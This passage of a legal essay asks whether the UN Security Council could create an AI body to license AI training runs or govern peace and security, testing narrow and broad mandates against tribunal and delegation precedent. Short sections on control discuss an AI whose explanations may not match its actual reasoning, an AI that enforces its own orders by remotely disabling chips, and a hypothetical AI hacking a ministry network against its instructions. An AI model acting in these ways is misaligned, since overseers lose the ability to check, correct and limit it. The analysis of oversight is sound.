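The remark in paragraph 43 should be read with some caution, even though it appears to rule out a governing AI with the broad mandate, which could enact laws binding on states. The judges were explaining why a rule about parliaments did not apply to them, and they immediately added that the Council can bind states. Eleven years later, in the case of the Bosnian Serb politician Momčilo Krajišnik, their successors described the Council as having acted "as a legislator" when it adopted the tribunal's statute. IRMCT's *Functions and powers*, part of a case-law collection kept by the court that took over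 the tribunal's remaining work, includes this passage alongside an extract from Tadić. Neither remark decided the case in which it appeared. Whether the Council may make general law depends on what it has done since Tadić, especially in 2001 and 2004.

### Objections from inside and outside the court

All five judges agreed that Tadić's appeal on this ground should fail, but Li Haopei, the Chinese judge, cast the one vote against examining the question. In his separate opinion (ICTY, 1995), he wrote that *Kompetenz-Kompetenz* lets a court decide only what its own statute covers. He argued that neither the statute nor the Charter gave the tribunal power to review the Council, so the review was "ultra vires and unlawful". He also thought judges were poorly suited to such a review because they had trained only in law and knew little of international politics.

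Li's opinion does not help anyone challenge a governing AI. If he was right, the resolution still stood and the tribunal had no authority to review it. On the arguments alone, I think the majority's view is better, because a court that imprisons people should be able to explain its legal authority to do so.

A more awkward problem with the majority's approach is that the judges were ruling on their own tribunal's existence. Sidhwa (1995), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sidhwa on the Defence Motion*, insisted that they would have to decide fearlessly even against the tribunal's interests, but left open what would happen if they found a serious flaw. He suggested that they might declare it and leave the Council to put things right, or carry on in the meantime. Neither sounds much like the response of a court that could really have ruled against itself. States' later conduct is better evidence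 than the judges' opinion. Governments paid for the tribunal for more than two decades and surrendered suspects to it, including Serbia's former president, Slobodan Milošević.

Škulić and Škundrić's *The Legality of Creation of the International Criminal Tribunal for Former Yugoslavia* reviews the tribunal's founding, the theoretical debate and the Tadić decision, and concludes that the tribunal was unlawful because Chapter VII gave the Council no authority to create it. The Charter's text leaves room for that view. Lawyers often read general words in the light of the examples that follow them, and a criminal court is not much like a trade embargo, which is one of the Charter's examples. If that view is right, both mandates fail at this premise, because an AI regulator would be a more unusual body for the Council to create than a court. But the view is hard to reconcile with the words "may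 include", which imply that the list of examples isn't exhaustive, and the Council went on to create more tribunals.

### Rwanda and Lebanon

The Council used the precedent within eighteen months. In November 1994, after the genocide in Rwanda, it set up a second tribunal through resolution 955. Some members had wanted to extend the Yugoslavia tribunal's jurisdiction and others wanted a fully separate court, according to the ICRC's *The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda*. They compromised on a new court that shared its prosecutor and appeals judges with the first, so the Council did not turn its existing tribunal into a general one.

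Rwanda's government had requested a tribunal but voted against the one the Council created, partly because it could not impose the death penalty. The killing had stopped four months before the vote. Both facts made the Tadić ruling harder to apply, since the judges in that case could point to a continuing war and to Bosnia's cooperation. Joseph Kanyabashi, a former mayor, challenged the Rwanda tribunal on similar grounds, and its trial judges rejected his motion on 18 June 1997. They left it to the Council to decide whether a threat to peace existed, noting that refugees and fighting can spread across borders. They said the end of the atrocities did not by itself restore peace, because peace also required justice. They accepted that placing duties directly on individuals was new but saw nothing unlawful in it.

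A decade after the genocide, another defendant, Joseph Nzirorera, argued that there was "no current threat to peace" in Rwanda, so the Council no longer had the authority to keep the tribunal going (*Nzirorera v Prosecutor*, ICTR, 2004). The argument did not end his trial, which was still under way when he died in 2010. A body that the Council creates under Chapter VII can evidently continue after the emergency that justified it has ended.

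The Council took this precedent further in Lebanon. After a bomb killed the former prime minister Rafik Hariri in 2005, the UN and the Lebanese government signed an agreement to create a special tribunal, but the speaker of Lebanon's parliament refused to call a session to ratify it. In resolution 1757 of May 2007, the Council brought the agreement's provisions into force without ratification, by ten votes to none, with China, Russia and three others abstaining. Because Lebanon's prime minister had asked the Council to do this, the case is a poor precedent for overriding a state whose government objects.

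Lawyers for Salim Ayyash and the other men accused of the bombing argued that the Council could not impose a treaty on Lebanon. In July 2012 the trial judges held that the resolution was the tribunal's legal basis and that they had no power to review it. The appeals judges upheld the decision in October, with their president, David Baragwanath, dissenting on the power of review. The majority's view on review is close to Li's, and it leaves the courts divided on whether a tribunal may examine its own creation, but it does not affect the broad reading of Article 41.

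In all three cases the Council created a court to try individuals for crimes connected with one country. When states wanted a permanent criminal court with general jurisdiction, they negotiated a treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, and the countries that disliked it did not join.

### Applying the ruling to a governing AI

The table sets the terms of the Yugoslavia tribunal beside those of the two imagined resolutions.

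| | Resolution 827 | Narrow mandate | Broad mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prosecute serious violations of the laws of war | License and inspect advanced AI development | Maintain international peace |
| Place | The former Yugoslavia | Every country | Every country |
| Rules to apply | Existing customary law | A size threshold fixed by the Council | Whatever the AI decides |
| Who must answer to it | Individuals, with states obliged to help | States, and through them companies | States |
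| End | A date to be fixed once peace returns | Five years unless renewed | None |

The narrow mandate fits the wording of Article 41 at least as well as the tribunal did. It involves no armed force, and a ban on unlicensed training runs is an economic restriction, which is closer to the article's examples than a criminal trial is. The judges' reasoning does not depend on the new body being made up of people, although they never had to consider any other kind.

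The licensing body's worldwide reach is less of a problem than it seems. Judge Sidhwa thought the Yugoslavia tribunal was valid because the Council had limited it in purpose, time and territory. He wrote in paragraph 63 that a court for international crimes everywhere might have been open to objection, since it would have had no connection with restoring peace in Yugoslavia. His concern was whether the remedy matched the threat. If the Council had validly found that dangerous AI development anywhere threatens the peace, a worldwide licensing body would match that threat better than a regional one.

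The precedent also helps because the tribunal, though it applied existing law to individuals, had power over states, which a governing AI would direct. Germany gave up its case against Tadić because, in the words of the appeals judges, it "was bound to" honour the tribunal's request. In 1997, in the case of the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić, the appeals judges held that the tribunal could issue binding orders to states for documents but could not punish a refusal. It could only report the state to the Council. Clause 5 of the narrow mandate has the same arrangement, and in both the duty to obey comes from the Council's own resolution.

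The AI's orders would be weightier than the tribunal's, however. The tribunal told governments to hand over a suspect or a file so that a trial could go ahead, whereas the main purpose of the AI scheme would be to tell governments that companies on their territory may not build a product. The tribunal also had a large body of law to apply, which states had accepted before the Council acted. No comparable law exists on which training runs are safe. As drafted, the narrow mandate sets the size at which a run needs a licence but not the grounds for refusing one, so the AI would have to invent them. The Council could fix this by writing those grounds into clause 3. It should also provide for applicants to receive reasons and a hearing. The fair-trial standard in paragraph 45 protects people accused of crimes and would not strictly apply to licences, but the judges relied on fair procedure heavily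 enough that a scheme without it would look much weaker.

With those changes, Tadić supports the creation of the narrow body, though not yet its power to command.

The broad mandate has almost none of the features the judges relied on. It has no limited purpose, and the AI would not apply existing law. Even on the wide reading, Article 41 lets the Council choose what kinds of measure to use against a threat it has found, but not delegate that choice. An AI that could issue orders on any matter would come close to being the lawmaking organ that, according to paragraph 43, the UN lacks.

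The International Court of Justice found that the UN Administrative Tribunal's judgments bound the General Assembly, which had created it, because the Assembly had intended to create a judicial body. The Tribunal gave final judgments only within a limited field. Supporters of the broad mandate might cite this precedent to argue that the Council could give up its right to overrule the AI, but independence protects a court's judgments in particular cases, and the reasoning does not extend to a body that makes policy for the world.

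The AI also could not rely on the tribunal's power to rule on its own jurisdiction, known as *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. Clause 3 resembles that power because it lets the AI judge for itself what is relevant to peace. But the appeals judges derived the power from their judicial role and used it to examine whether they had authority over Tadić, while the AI, under the broad mandate, would use it to decide how much authority it had over everyone.

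## Handing the Council's powers to an AI

The judges in Tadić did not regard the tribunal as a delegation of the Council's powers, so a governing AI's power to command states needs a separate justification in the law of delegation.

### What counts as delegation

Setting up a subsidiary organ does not in itself give the organ authority over anyone. The Council gave the Yugoslavia tribunal a function that the Council lacks, since it cannot hold criminal trials. In a delegation, the Council lets another body use one of the Council's own powers. Delegation needs more justification, because states that joined the UN agreed to obey the Council, not any body it might choose.

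The European Court of Human Rights made the same distinction in *Behrami and Saramati* (2007), a decision about peacekeepers in Kosovo. In paragraph 43, the Court used "delegation" to mean empowering another entity to exercise the Council's own function, and "authorising" to mean letting an entity do what the Council could not do itself. It noted that people use the two words interchangeably, which makes Council resolutions hard to classify from their wording alone.

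Even the narrow mandate involves delegation, because the Council could in principle make the licensing decisions itself. Whenever the AI refuses a licence, a government must stop a company from training a model, and the Council could order that by resolution, one training run at a time. Inspecting a data centre might count as something the Council cannot do itself, at least in practice.

### The conditions

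The Charter has no article on delegation, so the conditions for it come from scholars and a few court decisions. The most influential account is a 1999 book by the lawyer Danesh Sarooshi, *The United Nations and the Development of Collective Security*. Sarooshi argued that the Council can delegate only powers that are properly its own and must keep a degree of control throughout (Messineo 2011, *Things Could Only Get Better*). The Council must also specify a clear objective for the delegated power (Kirgis 1999, in a review headed *Decision-Making in the UN Security Council*).

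Sarooshi also argued that the Council must make the Article 39 finding itself. Every other power in Chapter VII depends on that finding, so a delegate with the power to make it could expand its own authority at will. States would also lose the protection of a vote among fifteen governments.

The Strasbourg judges adopted much of this theory. In 2000 an unexploded NATO bomb went off in Kosovo, killing one of Agim Behrami's sons and injuring another, and Behrami blamed French troops for failing to have it cleared. Ruzhdi Saramati had spent months in detention on the orders of KFOR, the peacekeeping force that NATO led there. Both men brought complaints against states that had sent troops. The judges declared the complaints inadmissible because they thought the UN was responsible, and the court has no power to judge the UN.

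To reach that result they had to decide whether the Council had lawfully delegated its powers. They wrote in paragraph 132 that a delegation must be "sufficiently limited" to leave collective security as centralised as the Charter requires. The Council had to retain "ultimate authority and control" and hand over only operational command. In paragraph 134 they found that it had done so in Kosovo, for five reasons:

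- Chapter VII allows the Council to delegate to states and international organisations.
- The power was one that the Council can delegate.
- The Council had delegated it explicitly and in advance.
- The resolution fixed the objectives, the roles and the means precisely enough.
- The force's leaders had to report to the Council.

An AI is neither a state nor an international organisation, but the same judges accepted that the Council had delegated powers to the UN's civil mission in Kosovo, a subsidiary organ. They also tolerated some broad wording because a founding resolution sets goals and leaves the detail to others. A single veto could keep the force in place, but they did not consider this decisive.

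Paragraph 132 also cites an older European case, Meroni (1958). The European Coal and Steel Community had left private bodies in Brussels to run a scheme for evening out scrap metal prices, and a steel company challenged its bill. The Community's court annulled the bill. It held that clearly defined executive powers could be delegated if their use could be reviewed against objective criteria, but that wide discretion could not, because the delegate's choices would then replace those of the responsible body. Meroni is not UN law, but its distinction closely resembles the one between the narrow and broad mandates.

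### How far to trust these conditions

Messineo reports that legal commentators almost universally criticised Behrami, as did the UN Secretariat and the International Law Commission. They objected mainly that the judges had treated the UN alone as responsible for soldiers under NATO command. The judges themselves had said in paragraph 122 that they were only looking for a plausible basis in the Charter, not giving an authoritative reading of it.

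Four years later, the court reached a different result in Al-Jedda (2011). British troops had held Hilal Al-Jedda in Basra for three years without charge, under a Council authorisation much like the one for Kosovo. The judges decided that the UN had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over the force in Iraq, and that Britain was responsible for the detention. They said Kosovo had been different. Messineo finds the distinction unconvincing and concludes that Behrami is no longer good law on who is responsible for authorised forces.

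Messineo also thinks Sarooshi's theory confuses what ought to be with what is. The Council may have a duty to keep control of its delegates, but it doesn't follow that it has control. He sees an authorisation of force as simply a permission, which makes lawful something the Charter would otherwise forbid.

That may well be the better account of KFOR, but it would not help a governing AI. Permission to act is of little use to a body that has to give binding orders. The AI needs a share of the Council's power to bind states, so the conditions on delegation are still the natural test, even if their exact content is open to dispute. Al-Jedda makes those conditions harder to meet, because the judges looked at who was really in charge.

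### Bodies that have held the Council's powers

The Council experimented with delegation after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In resolution 687 it declared Iraq liable for the direct losses from its invasion of Kuwait, and it then set up the UN Compensation Commission to work out who was owed what. By 2022 the commission had paid about $52 billion to some 1.5 million claimants from a levy on Iraqi oil exports. Its governing council had the same fifteen member states as the Security Council, but it made decisions by nine votes and no member had a veto.

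The commission is also a modest precedent for automated judgment. It received about 2.7 million claims, too many to examine one by one, so its staff matched claims by computer against border records and used sampling and statistical models for many of the rest. Panels of human experts approved the methods and recommended the awards.

The Council also had a commission mark out the border between Iraq and Kuwait. The commission had three independent experts and one member from each country, and its task was to apply a line that the two governments had agreed in 1963. Iraq stopped attending before the commission finished in May 1993, and the Council then adopted a resolution declaring the result final. Deciding borders and compensation was new for the Council, but Marschik (2005) points out in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that the Council was still dealing with one conflict in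 one place.

Sanctions committees are the closest parallel to the narrow mandate. A Council resolution requires all states to freeze the assets of, say, members of a terrorist group, and a committee decides whose names go on the list. A proposal usually succeeds if no committee member objects within a set number of days. The delegation itself has been fairly uncontroversial because the committee's members are the same fifteen states that sit on the Council. An AI in the committee's place would apply rules in the same way, but those states would no longer make the listing decisions.

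The Council has set much looser limits when authorising states to use force. It cannot order them to fight, so it relies on volunteers, who want freedom to run their own campaigns. In November 1990 it authorised states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to free the country and to restore peace and security in the area. Kirgis notes that the phrase about restoring peace came from a 1950 resolution on Korea, and that in both wars states used it to justify fighting beyond the borders of the state under attack. The 1990 authorisation had no end date, and the United States and Britain relied on it again when they invaded Iraq in 2003. Later authorisations have usually had time limits, partly because other states disliked that experience.

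The Council went further in 1999, when it put UN missions in charge of all lawmaking and administration in Kosovo and East Timor. However, each mission governed only one territory and was led by a UN official who reported to the Council.

### The Board of Peace for Gaza

In November 2025 the Council adopted a resolution giving wide powers to the Board of Peace, a body that it had not created and whose members it does not choose. The Board comes from President Trump's plan to end the war in Gaza, which names Trump as the Board's chairman. The resolution passed by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining.

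The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803* (2025) "welcomes" the Board as a transitional administration with its own international legal personality. It authorises the Board to set up bodies to govern and rebuild Gaza, including a committee of Palestinian technocrats to run daily services, and to take on "any such additional tasks as may be necessary" for the plan. The Board and participating states may also form a stabilisation force, which operates under the Board's strategic guidance and can use "all necessary measures". These powers end on 31 December 2027 unless the Council decides otherwise, and the Board must report to the Council in writing every six months.

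The resolution does not mention Chapter VII. It finds only that the situation in Gaza "threatens the regional peace and the security of neighboring states", which is not quite the language of Article 39. According to Chatham House's *What is Security Council Resolution 2803, and what does it mean* (2025), a country in the region seems to have resisted clear Chapter VII authority, and the compromise "fudges the issue". An article in The Nation, an American magazine, argued that the Council cannot authorise force without invoking the chapter. *The Security Council as Architect* (2025), from the American Society of International Law, nevertheless treated the force in Gaza as authorised under Chapter VII. This second reading is more convincing, because the Council has no other power to let a force use all necessary measures. A resolution on AI should still name the chapter, because the AI's orders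 would achieve little if states could argue that they were optional.

Members complained that the Board's mandate was vague, even as most of them voted for the resolution. Slovenia asked for "clear terms of reference", and China said the text had little detail on how the Board would work or who would be on it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza* (2025). The United States acknowledged the concerns but said a vote against the text was "a vote to return to war".

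Legal criticism since then has focused on control. JURIST's *A Veto You Can't See* (2026) questions whether the Council can lend Chapter VII authority to an outside body it cannot staff or review, and whether that body's acts would count as the UN's. Trump chairs the Board personally and for an indefinite term, so a change of government in Washington would not remove him. Other critics, including Shah in *The Board of Peace* (2026), argue that the resolution is illegal because it violates the Palestinians' right to self-determination.

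Defenders can point to the resolution itself. Just Security, an American law journal, considers that the Board may rely on the resolution as legal authority for the actions in Gaza that the resolution specifies. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, considers that the Board has "derivative legality" under the Charter, but that its legal foundation is fragile and its accountability underdeveloped.

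The Board has also outgrown its mandate. On 22 January 2026, 20 states signed a charter for it that rests on a different concept from the one the Council had endorsed, according to OSW's *Trump's Board of Peace* (2026). Brodén thinks the Board had gone far beyond what the Council intended (*The Board of Peace*, a Swedish commentary, 2026). Opinio Juris' *The Charter of the Board of Peace* (2026) finds that much of the charter would be ultra vires if the Board owes its existence to resolution 2803, but finds an equally strong case that the Board exists because of the charter alone. The same uncertainty would surround an AI system that a company had built and used for other purposes before the Council appointed it, and the system would keep operating even if the Council withdrew its authority.

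The Board has so far reported on schedule, in May and November 2026. Shah complains that the first report had little detail. In the second, the Board blamed both Israel and Hamas for breaking their commitments, as Cornwell (2026) reported in *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas*. Lee and Amiri (2026) reported in *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza, warning of ceasefire collapse* that Israel had still not let the Board's civil administration start work in Gaza. The Board urged the Council to support the agreement.

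Resolution 2803 is the best precedent for giving public power to an outsider with hardly any supervision, but it offers little support for letting an outsider give orders to states. The Council authorised the Board to act without requiring any government to obey it, and the resolution only "calls upon" members to recognise the Board's acts.

The table measures all these bodies against Sarooshi's conditions, together with the two imagined mandates.

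| Body | How clearly the Council defined its task | How the Council kept control | Who found the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation Commission | Value losses for which Iraq was already liable | Same fifteen states on its governing council | The Council |
| Boundary commission | Mark a line agreed in 1963 | The Council endorsed the result | The Council |
| Sanctions committees | Apply the Council's criteria to particular names | Same fifteen states | The Council |
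| Coalition against Iraq, 1990 | Free Kuwait and restore peace in the area | Reports, with no end date | The Council |
| Board of Peace | Govern and rebuild Gaza, with open-ended extra tasks | Reports and an end date | The Council |
| Narrow mandate | License training runs above a fixed size | The Council can overrule orders; five-year limit | The Council |
| Broad mandate | Issue orders on anything relevant to peace | None | In effect, the AI |

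The broad mandate fails every test. The Council would make one finding, about AI, and the AI would then decide what else affects peace. The AI would in effect be making new Article 39 findings. Even the 1990 coalition, the loosest of the precedents, had a particular aggressor to fight.

The narrow mandate does much better, but it has the weakness identified in Meroni. As long as clause 3 contains no grounds for refusing a licence, the AI would make the most important choice.

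### An AI as organ or agent

All the earlier delegates were groups of people, but Article 29 does not require that. The International Law Commission's 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations define an organ broadly, as any "person or entity" with that status under the organisation's rules. They define an agent as an official "or other person or entity" that the organisation has charged with carrying out one of its functions. The International Court of Justice mentioned only persons when it defined a UN agent in 1949. The commission added entities because organisations also act through companies and other bodies.

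Its members were surely not thinking of software. Reading "entity" to require legal personality, such as a company has, would exclude far too much, because UN organs generally have no personality of their own. If the Council declared an AI system to be its organ, it would probably be one under the UN's rules.

The better objection is that an AI may not be accountable to the Council in the way a body run by people is. The judges in Behrami described the UN's mission in Kosovo as "directly and fully answerable" to the Council. The Council could alter an AI system or switch it off, but it could not dismiss it in disgrace, and damage to its reputation might not affect its behavior. Lawyers have never had to say whether an organ must be accountable in that way.

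A careful drafter would avoid the question of whether an AI can be an organ by creating an office with a human director to operate the AI. The office would be the organ, and the AI would be its equipment. Nobody could object to the office's legal status, and people would instead argue about whether the director or the software makes the decisions.

### Who answers for its wrongs

The UN is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority, so the AI's status matters most when it misbehaves. Messineo explains that a state is responsible for everything its organs do on duty, including things it told them not to do, but when outsiders act on its instructions, it is not responsible for conduct that contravenes those instructions. He regrets that the 2011 articles blur this distinction for international organisations by using the word "agent" for both groups.

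Suppose the AI suspects an unlicensed training run and breaks into a ministry's network to look for evidence, although its instructions forbid this. If the AI or the office running it is an organ, the UN is responsible for the break-in, but if the Council has only hired a company's product, the UN could argue that the break-in was not its own act. States that expect to receive orders should therefore insist that the founding resolution create an organ. A state would not have to prove that the AI meant any harm, because the 2011 articles have no general requirement of intent.

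Compensation may be hard to get because the UN has immunity in national courts. When its peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people, the UN rejected the victims' claims and American judges upheld its immunity. A company that lost a billion dollars because the AI misread its electricity use might also get nothing, unless the resolution set up a claims process.

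The government that carries out an order may be responsible too. Its police would close the site, and Al-Jedda shows that judges may hold a state responsible for what its forces do under a Council mandate. Article 17 of the 2011 articles also makes an organisation responsible if it evades its obligations by ordering its members to do what it may not do itself.

A company would probably build the AI and might keep running the servers and updating the model. If that company could change how the AI decides on licences, the Council would in practice have delegated power to it, perhaps including power over its competitors. The judges in Behrami relied on the fact that the Council had delegated its powers explicitly, so the resolution should specify who holds the model and who may alter it, and require the Council's approval for any major change.

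### A human board

Supporters might propose that a board of people issue the orders and that the resolution require them to follow the AI's output. This would give the Council a conventional organ, with a person's signature on every order, but the AI would still exercise the discretion.

National courts have dealt with this problem. In a 1970 English case, a housing minister refused permission for a gravel pit because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The judge quashed the decision because the housing minister had in effect let the agriculture minister make it. Wood and Sthoeger rightly warn against importing national legal concepts into the Charter, but the point hardly depends on English law. If there are limits on what the Council can delegate, it cannot avoid them by adding people who have no choice but to adopt the AI's decisions.

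If a board could reject the AI's advice, its members would hold the delegated power and the AI would be an adviser, much as statistical models were at the Compensation Commission. This would raise little legal difficulty. In practice the board might still approve everything, particularly if it had hundreds of applications to decide each week and no staff able to check the system's reasoning. The resolution could require the board to give written reasons and require independent checks on a sample of cases. It could also let the board decide an application without waiting for the AI, since a board that cannot work without the system is not really free to disagree with it.

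### Control without understanding

Security Council ambassadors have never understood in detail what their delegates do. They could not have planned NATO's patrols in Kosovo, and the judges in Behrami did not require them to. If the ambassadors do not understand how an AI works, that alone does not show that the Council has lost control of it.

The Council needs a way to tell whether its delegate is keeping to the mandate. A general who exceeds his orders leaves witnesses and documents, and other officers can usually say why he did it. An AI system can produce an explanation for any decision, but that may not be how it reached the decision. Yoshua Bengio told the Council in September 2025 that scientists "still do not know how to design AIs that will not harm people" and that will always follow instructions. If the Council cannot check the system's reasons, the duty to report becomes a formality,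 because the system is reporting on itself.

Revoking the AI's legal authority and physically shutting it down are separate problems. A governing AI has no police, so its power lasts only as long as states have a duty to obey it. Unless a permanent member vetoed the move, the Council could end that duty with another resolution, and governments would then be free to ignore the AI even if nobody could shut down the software. This safeguard disappears if the AI can enforce its own orders, for example by switching off computer chips remotely. The narrow mandate does not give the AI the means to do this, and the founding resolution should forbid it from having them.

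Control thus has a formal side and a factual one. Under Behrami, clause 6 of the narrow mandate would probably be enough, because the Council keeps the right to overrule any order. Under Al-Jedda, a judge would ask whether the Council ever looked at the orders and could have prevented a bad one. The Council adopts only about fifty resolutions a year, so it could not review thousands of licences itself. It would need a committee with technical staff, which the draft does not provide. The broad mandate fails even the formal test, because it contains no right to overrule.

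The UN's leadership takes a stricter view where lives are at stake. At the same debate in September 2025, Guterres said that "Humanity’s fate cannot be left to an algorithm", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. He wanted human control and judgment in every use of force, and wanted humans to make any decision on nuclear weapons. Portugal's president added that responsibility for the use of force cannot and should not be delegated.

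These were political positions, and Guterres was calling for a binding ban on autonomous weapons by 2026 because states had not agreed on one. But they show the resistance a resolution would meet if it let an AI authorise force. They are less relevant to licences, although an order that cut off a hospital's computers could also kill people.

### One order, from issue to enforcement

Suppose a company is training a large model in a country that has no seat on the Council. The governing AI seeks to close the data centre, and the country's government objects.

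Under the narrow mandate, the AI could lawfully order the government to stop the training run but not to shut the whole site. Clause 3 lets it refuse or withdraw a licence for a training run but does not mention closing buildings, and the same site may also store bank accounts and medical records.

The government replies that the run is too small to need a licence. The AI can then order an inspection, and the government must admit the inspectors under clause 4. This duty comes from the Council's resolution, which binds the country under Article 25. If the inspectors find that the run is below the threshold, the AI has no authority over it, no matter how dangerous it rates the model.

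If the run is above the threshold, the government can ask the Council to overrule the order. Under the draft, the order stays in force in the meantime, so the training has to stop at once. The Council can overrule the AI only with nine votes and no veto. It does not have to consider the request, and if it does nothing, the order stands.

The burden should instead fall on those who want an order to stay in force. A better clause would let urgent orders take effect immediately but lapse after thirty days unless a committee of Council members confirmed them. The committee could vote as the Compensation Commission's governing council did, by nine votes without a veto, so that no single member could block an order to protect a friendly company. Fifteen governments would then take responsibility for every lasting order, which would answer most of the objections about control.

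If the government still refuses, the AI reports the violation and takes no further action. The Council can then negotiate, impose sanctions by a new resolution or choose not to respond. It could also authorise willing states to use force under Article 42 if it decided that sanctions were inadequate. At each step, people decide how much harm to risk in order to stop one training run.

Under the broad mandate, the AI would not need to show that the run was above any threshold or that it involved AI at all. The AI could order the data centre to close because it served one side's army in a border dispute, or because its water use might lead to a quarrel with a neighbouring state. Clause 4 would require the government to obey as if the Council itself had decided, and the draft provides no way for the government to request a review.

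If the government refused, the AI could order the other 192 members to stop selling the country chips, to cut its internet cables or to end all trade with it. Governments that thought the order absurd would also be legally bound to comply, and the AI could order sanctions against those that did not. The dispute over one building might disrupt a whole region's economy without any government having voted for the sanctions.

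The AI would lack legal power only if sanctions failed and it needed armed force, because clause 5 covers Article 41 measures, which exclude force. The judges in Behrami relied on an explicit delegation of security powers, and a general phrase about peace does not explicitly grant the power to start a war, although the AI's supporters might argue that orders "on any matter" include military ones. The AI also could not oblige members to send troops, because the Council does not have that power and so cannot delegate it.

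## Making general law for all states: resolutions 1373 and 1540

The Council cannot give an AI a power that it lacks itself. Both imagined resolutions would bind every state to lasting rules about AI that are not tied to any particular war or government, and the Charter does not plainly allow the Council to make such rules. The judges in Tadić remarked in 1995 that the UN has no legislature, but in 2001 the Council adopted resolution 1373, which is very much like a statute.

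### What makes a resolution legislative

A legislative resolution imposes general duties on all states, with no time limit and no tie to a particular conflict. Hou (2022), in *Legitimatizing UN Security Council as Legislator*, complains that lawyers usually identify such resolutions by instinct, and sets out three criteria. The text must be binding, which excludes recommendations and presidential statements. It must be abstract, describing a kind of conduct rather than a single event. It must also be general enough to cover an open-ended class of states or people. Smit Duijzentkunst (2008), in *Interpretation of legislative Security Council resolutions*, uses much the same definition and stresses that the duties have no limit in space or time.

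Ordinary sanctions also bind every state, but they have a target and a demand. In October 1999 the Council banned flights by the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, and froze their assets to make them surrender Osama bin Laden. The sanctions would have lost their purpose if the Taliban had complied. In January 2002, after the Taliban fell, the Council lifted the flight ban and extended the freeze to members of al-Qaeda and their associates anywhere in the world, as Stromseth (2003) describes in *An Imperial Security Council?*. The sanctions were no longer tied to a territory, but they were still directed at a named enemy.

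Wood and Sthoeger think the label "legislation" gets too much weight. An arms embargo on one country also sets binding rules, so in a loose sense the Council legislates all the time. They would instead ask whether the Council may respond to a worldwide danger with rules for all states.

### Resolution 1373

The Council adopted resolution 1373 unanimously on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The UN Security Council (2001) declared in the preamble that the attacks, "like any act of international terrorism", were a threat to international peace and security. The finding therefore did not depend on who carried them out or on events in Afghanistan.

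Under the resolution every state must:

- make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist acts
- freeze the assets of people who commit or attempt such acts
- deny terrorists a safe haven and bring them to justice
- control its borders and prevent the forging of travel documents

The Council also set up a Counter-Terrorism Committee of all fifteen members and asked every government to report to it within 90 days.

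Most of resolution 1373's rules on money came from a 1999 treaty on the financing of terrorism, which had only four parties when the Council acted. The United States, which wrote the resolution, was not yet one of them. It ratified the treaty in June 2002 (Szasz, 2002, *The Security Council Starts Legislating*). The Council only called on states to join the treaty, but it made the treaty's main duties binding on all of them.

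States outside the Council could not object beforehand, because the Council held no public debate before the vote. Musmeci (2023), in *Taking Stock*, attributes the lack of protest to this and to the mood after the attacks. Costa Rica did tell the General Assembly that October that the Council had, for the first time in history, legislated for the rest of the international community. Tsagourias (2011), in *Security Council Legislation, Article 2(7) of the UN Charter*, cites the Assembly's records for this statement.

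Governments mostly complied, at least on paper. Stromseth reports that by January 2003 all but thirteen of the 191 members had told the committee what they were doing. Twenty-four states had joined all twelve main treaties against terrorism, up from two before the attacks. The financing treaty now has 188 parties. Few treaties have gained parties that fast, and the resolution is a large part of the reason.

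Resolution 1373 also left a large gap by not defining terrorism, so each government could write its own definition into its criminal law. India's home minister, L. K. Advani, told parliament that the resolution made it India's duty to pass the Prevention of Terrorism Act, according to *Anti-Terrorism Resolutions*. Parliament passed the act in 2002 and repealed it two years later, after complaints that the police had abused it.

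### Resolution 1540

In early 2004 the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons dealt mainly with governments and much less with private dealers or terrorists. The United States and Britain proposed that the Council close this gap itself.

Germany's ambassador, who held the Council presidency that April, told reporters that resolution 1373 was a first step and that the Council would need to do more and more such legislative work. Talmon (2005) opens *The Security Council as World Legislature* with this remark.

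Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, forbids states to help non-state actors obtain weapons of mass destruction. States must also pass and enforce laws against private manufacture, possession, transport or use of such weapons. They must guard and account for the materials needed to make them, and control exports. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so it does not limit governments' own arsenals. Another committee of the whole Council collects reports.

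This time there was an open debate first, on 22 April, and many governments used it to complain:

| State | What it told the Council about the draft |
|---|---|
| India | The Council was taking on ever wider powers to legislate for the world. India would not accept duties from treaties it had not joined. |
| Pakistan | The Council had no clear right to prescribe laws to member states, and the danger was not imminent. |
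| Indonesia and Iran | The Charter gives the Council no authority to act as a global legislature. |
| Nepal | The Council was creating the equivalent of a treaty "by its fiat". |
| Cuba | Some power might treat the text as advance permission to use force. |
| Namibia | States should fill gaps in the law by negotiation. |
| Switzerland | The Council may legislate only in exceptional circumstances and for an urgent need. |
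| Singapore | A treaty would be ideal, but there was no time for one. |

India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons and had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they had particular reason to dislike the precedent. Pakistan, then a Council member, still voted for the resolution, as did the other fourteen members. Two of them, Algeria and the Philippines, said that the Council was doing something exceptional. The sponsors had made some concessions by then, and the final text states that it does not alter any state's rights under the weapons treaties.

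Wood and Sthoeger say that the doubts about resolution 1540 were mostly about whether the Council should legislate, not whether it could. That fits the Swiss statement fairly well, but not the statements of Indonesia and Iran, which were plainly about the Council's legal powers. States that later complied may have dropped that argument, or they may just have wanted to avoid defending the private sale of weapons such as nerve gas.

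### Does Chapter VII allow general rules?

Both sides begin with Article 39. The British lawyer Matthew Happold argues that the Council's role is essentially reactive, in that it identifies something that has happened and then acts to restore order. Wood and Sthoeger reply that the article does not mention particular situations. Breaches of the peace and acts of aggression are bound to be particular events, but a threat can be diffuse. Talmon likewise thinks the Council must be able to deal with abstract threats as well as specific ones. Their reading fits the text better and makes more sense, because a threat is no less dangerous when it exists everywhere.

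Wood himself wrote in the 1990s that the Council "does not lay down new rules of general application". He and Sthoeger explain that this described what the Council did at the time, not what it was allowed to do. That is a reasonable defence, although it shows how new the practice of making such rules was.

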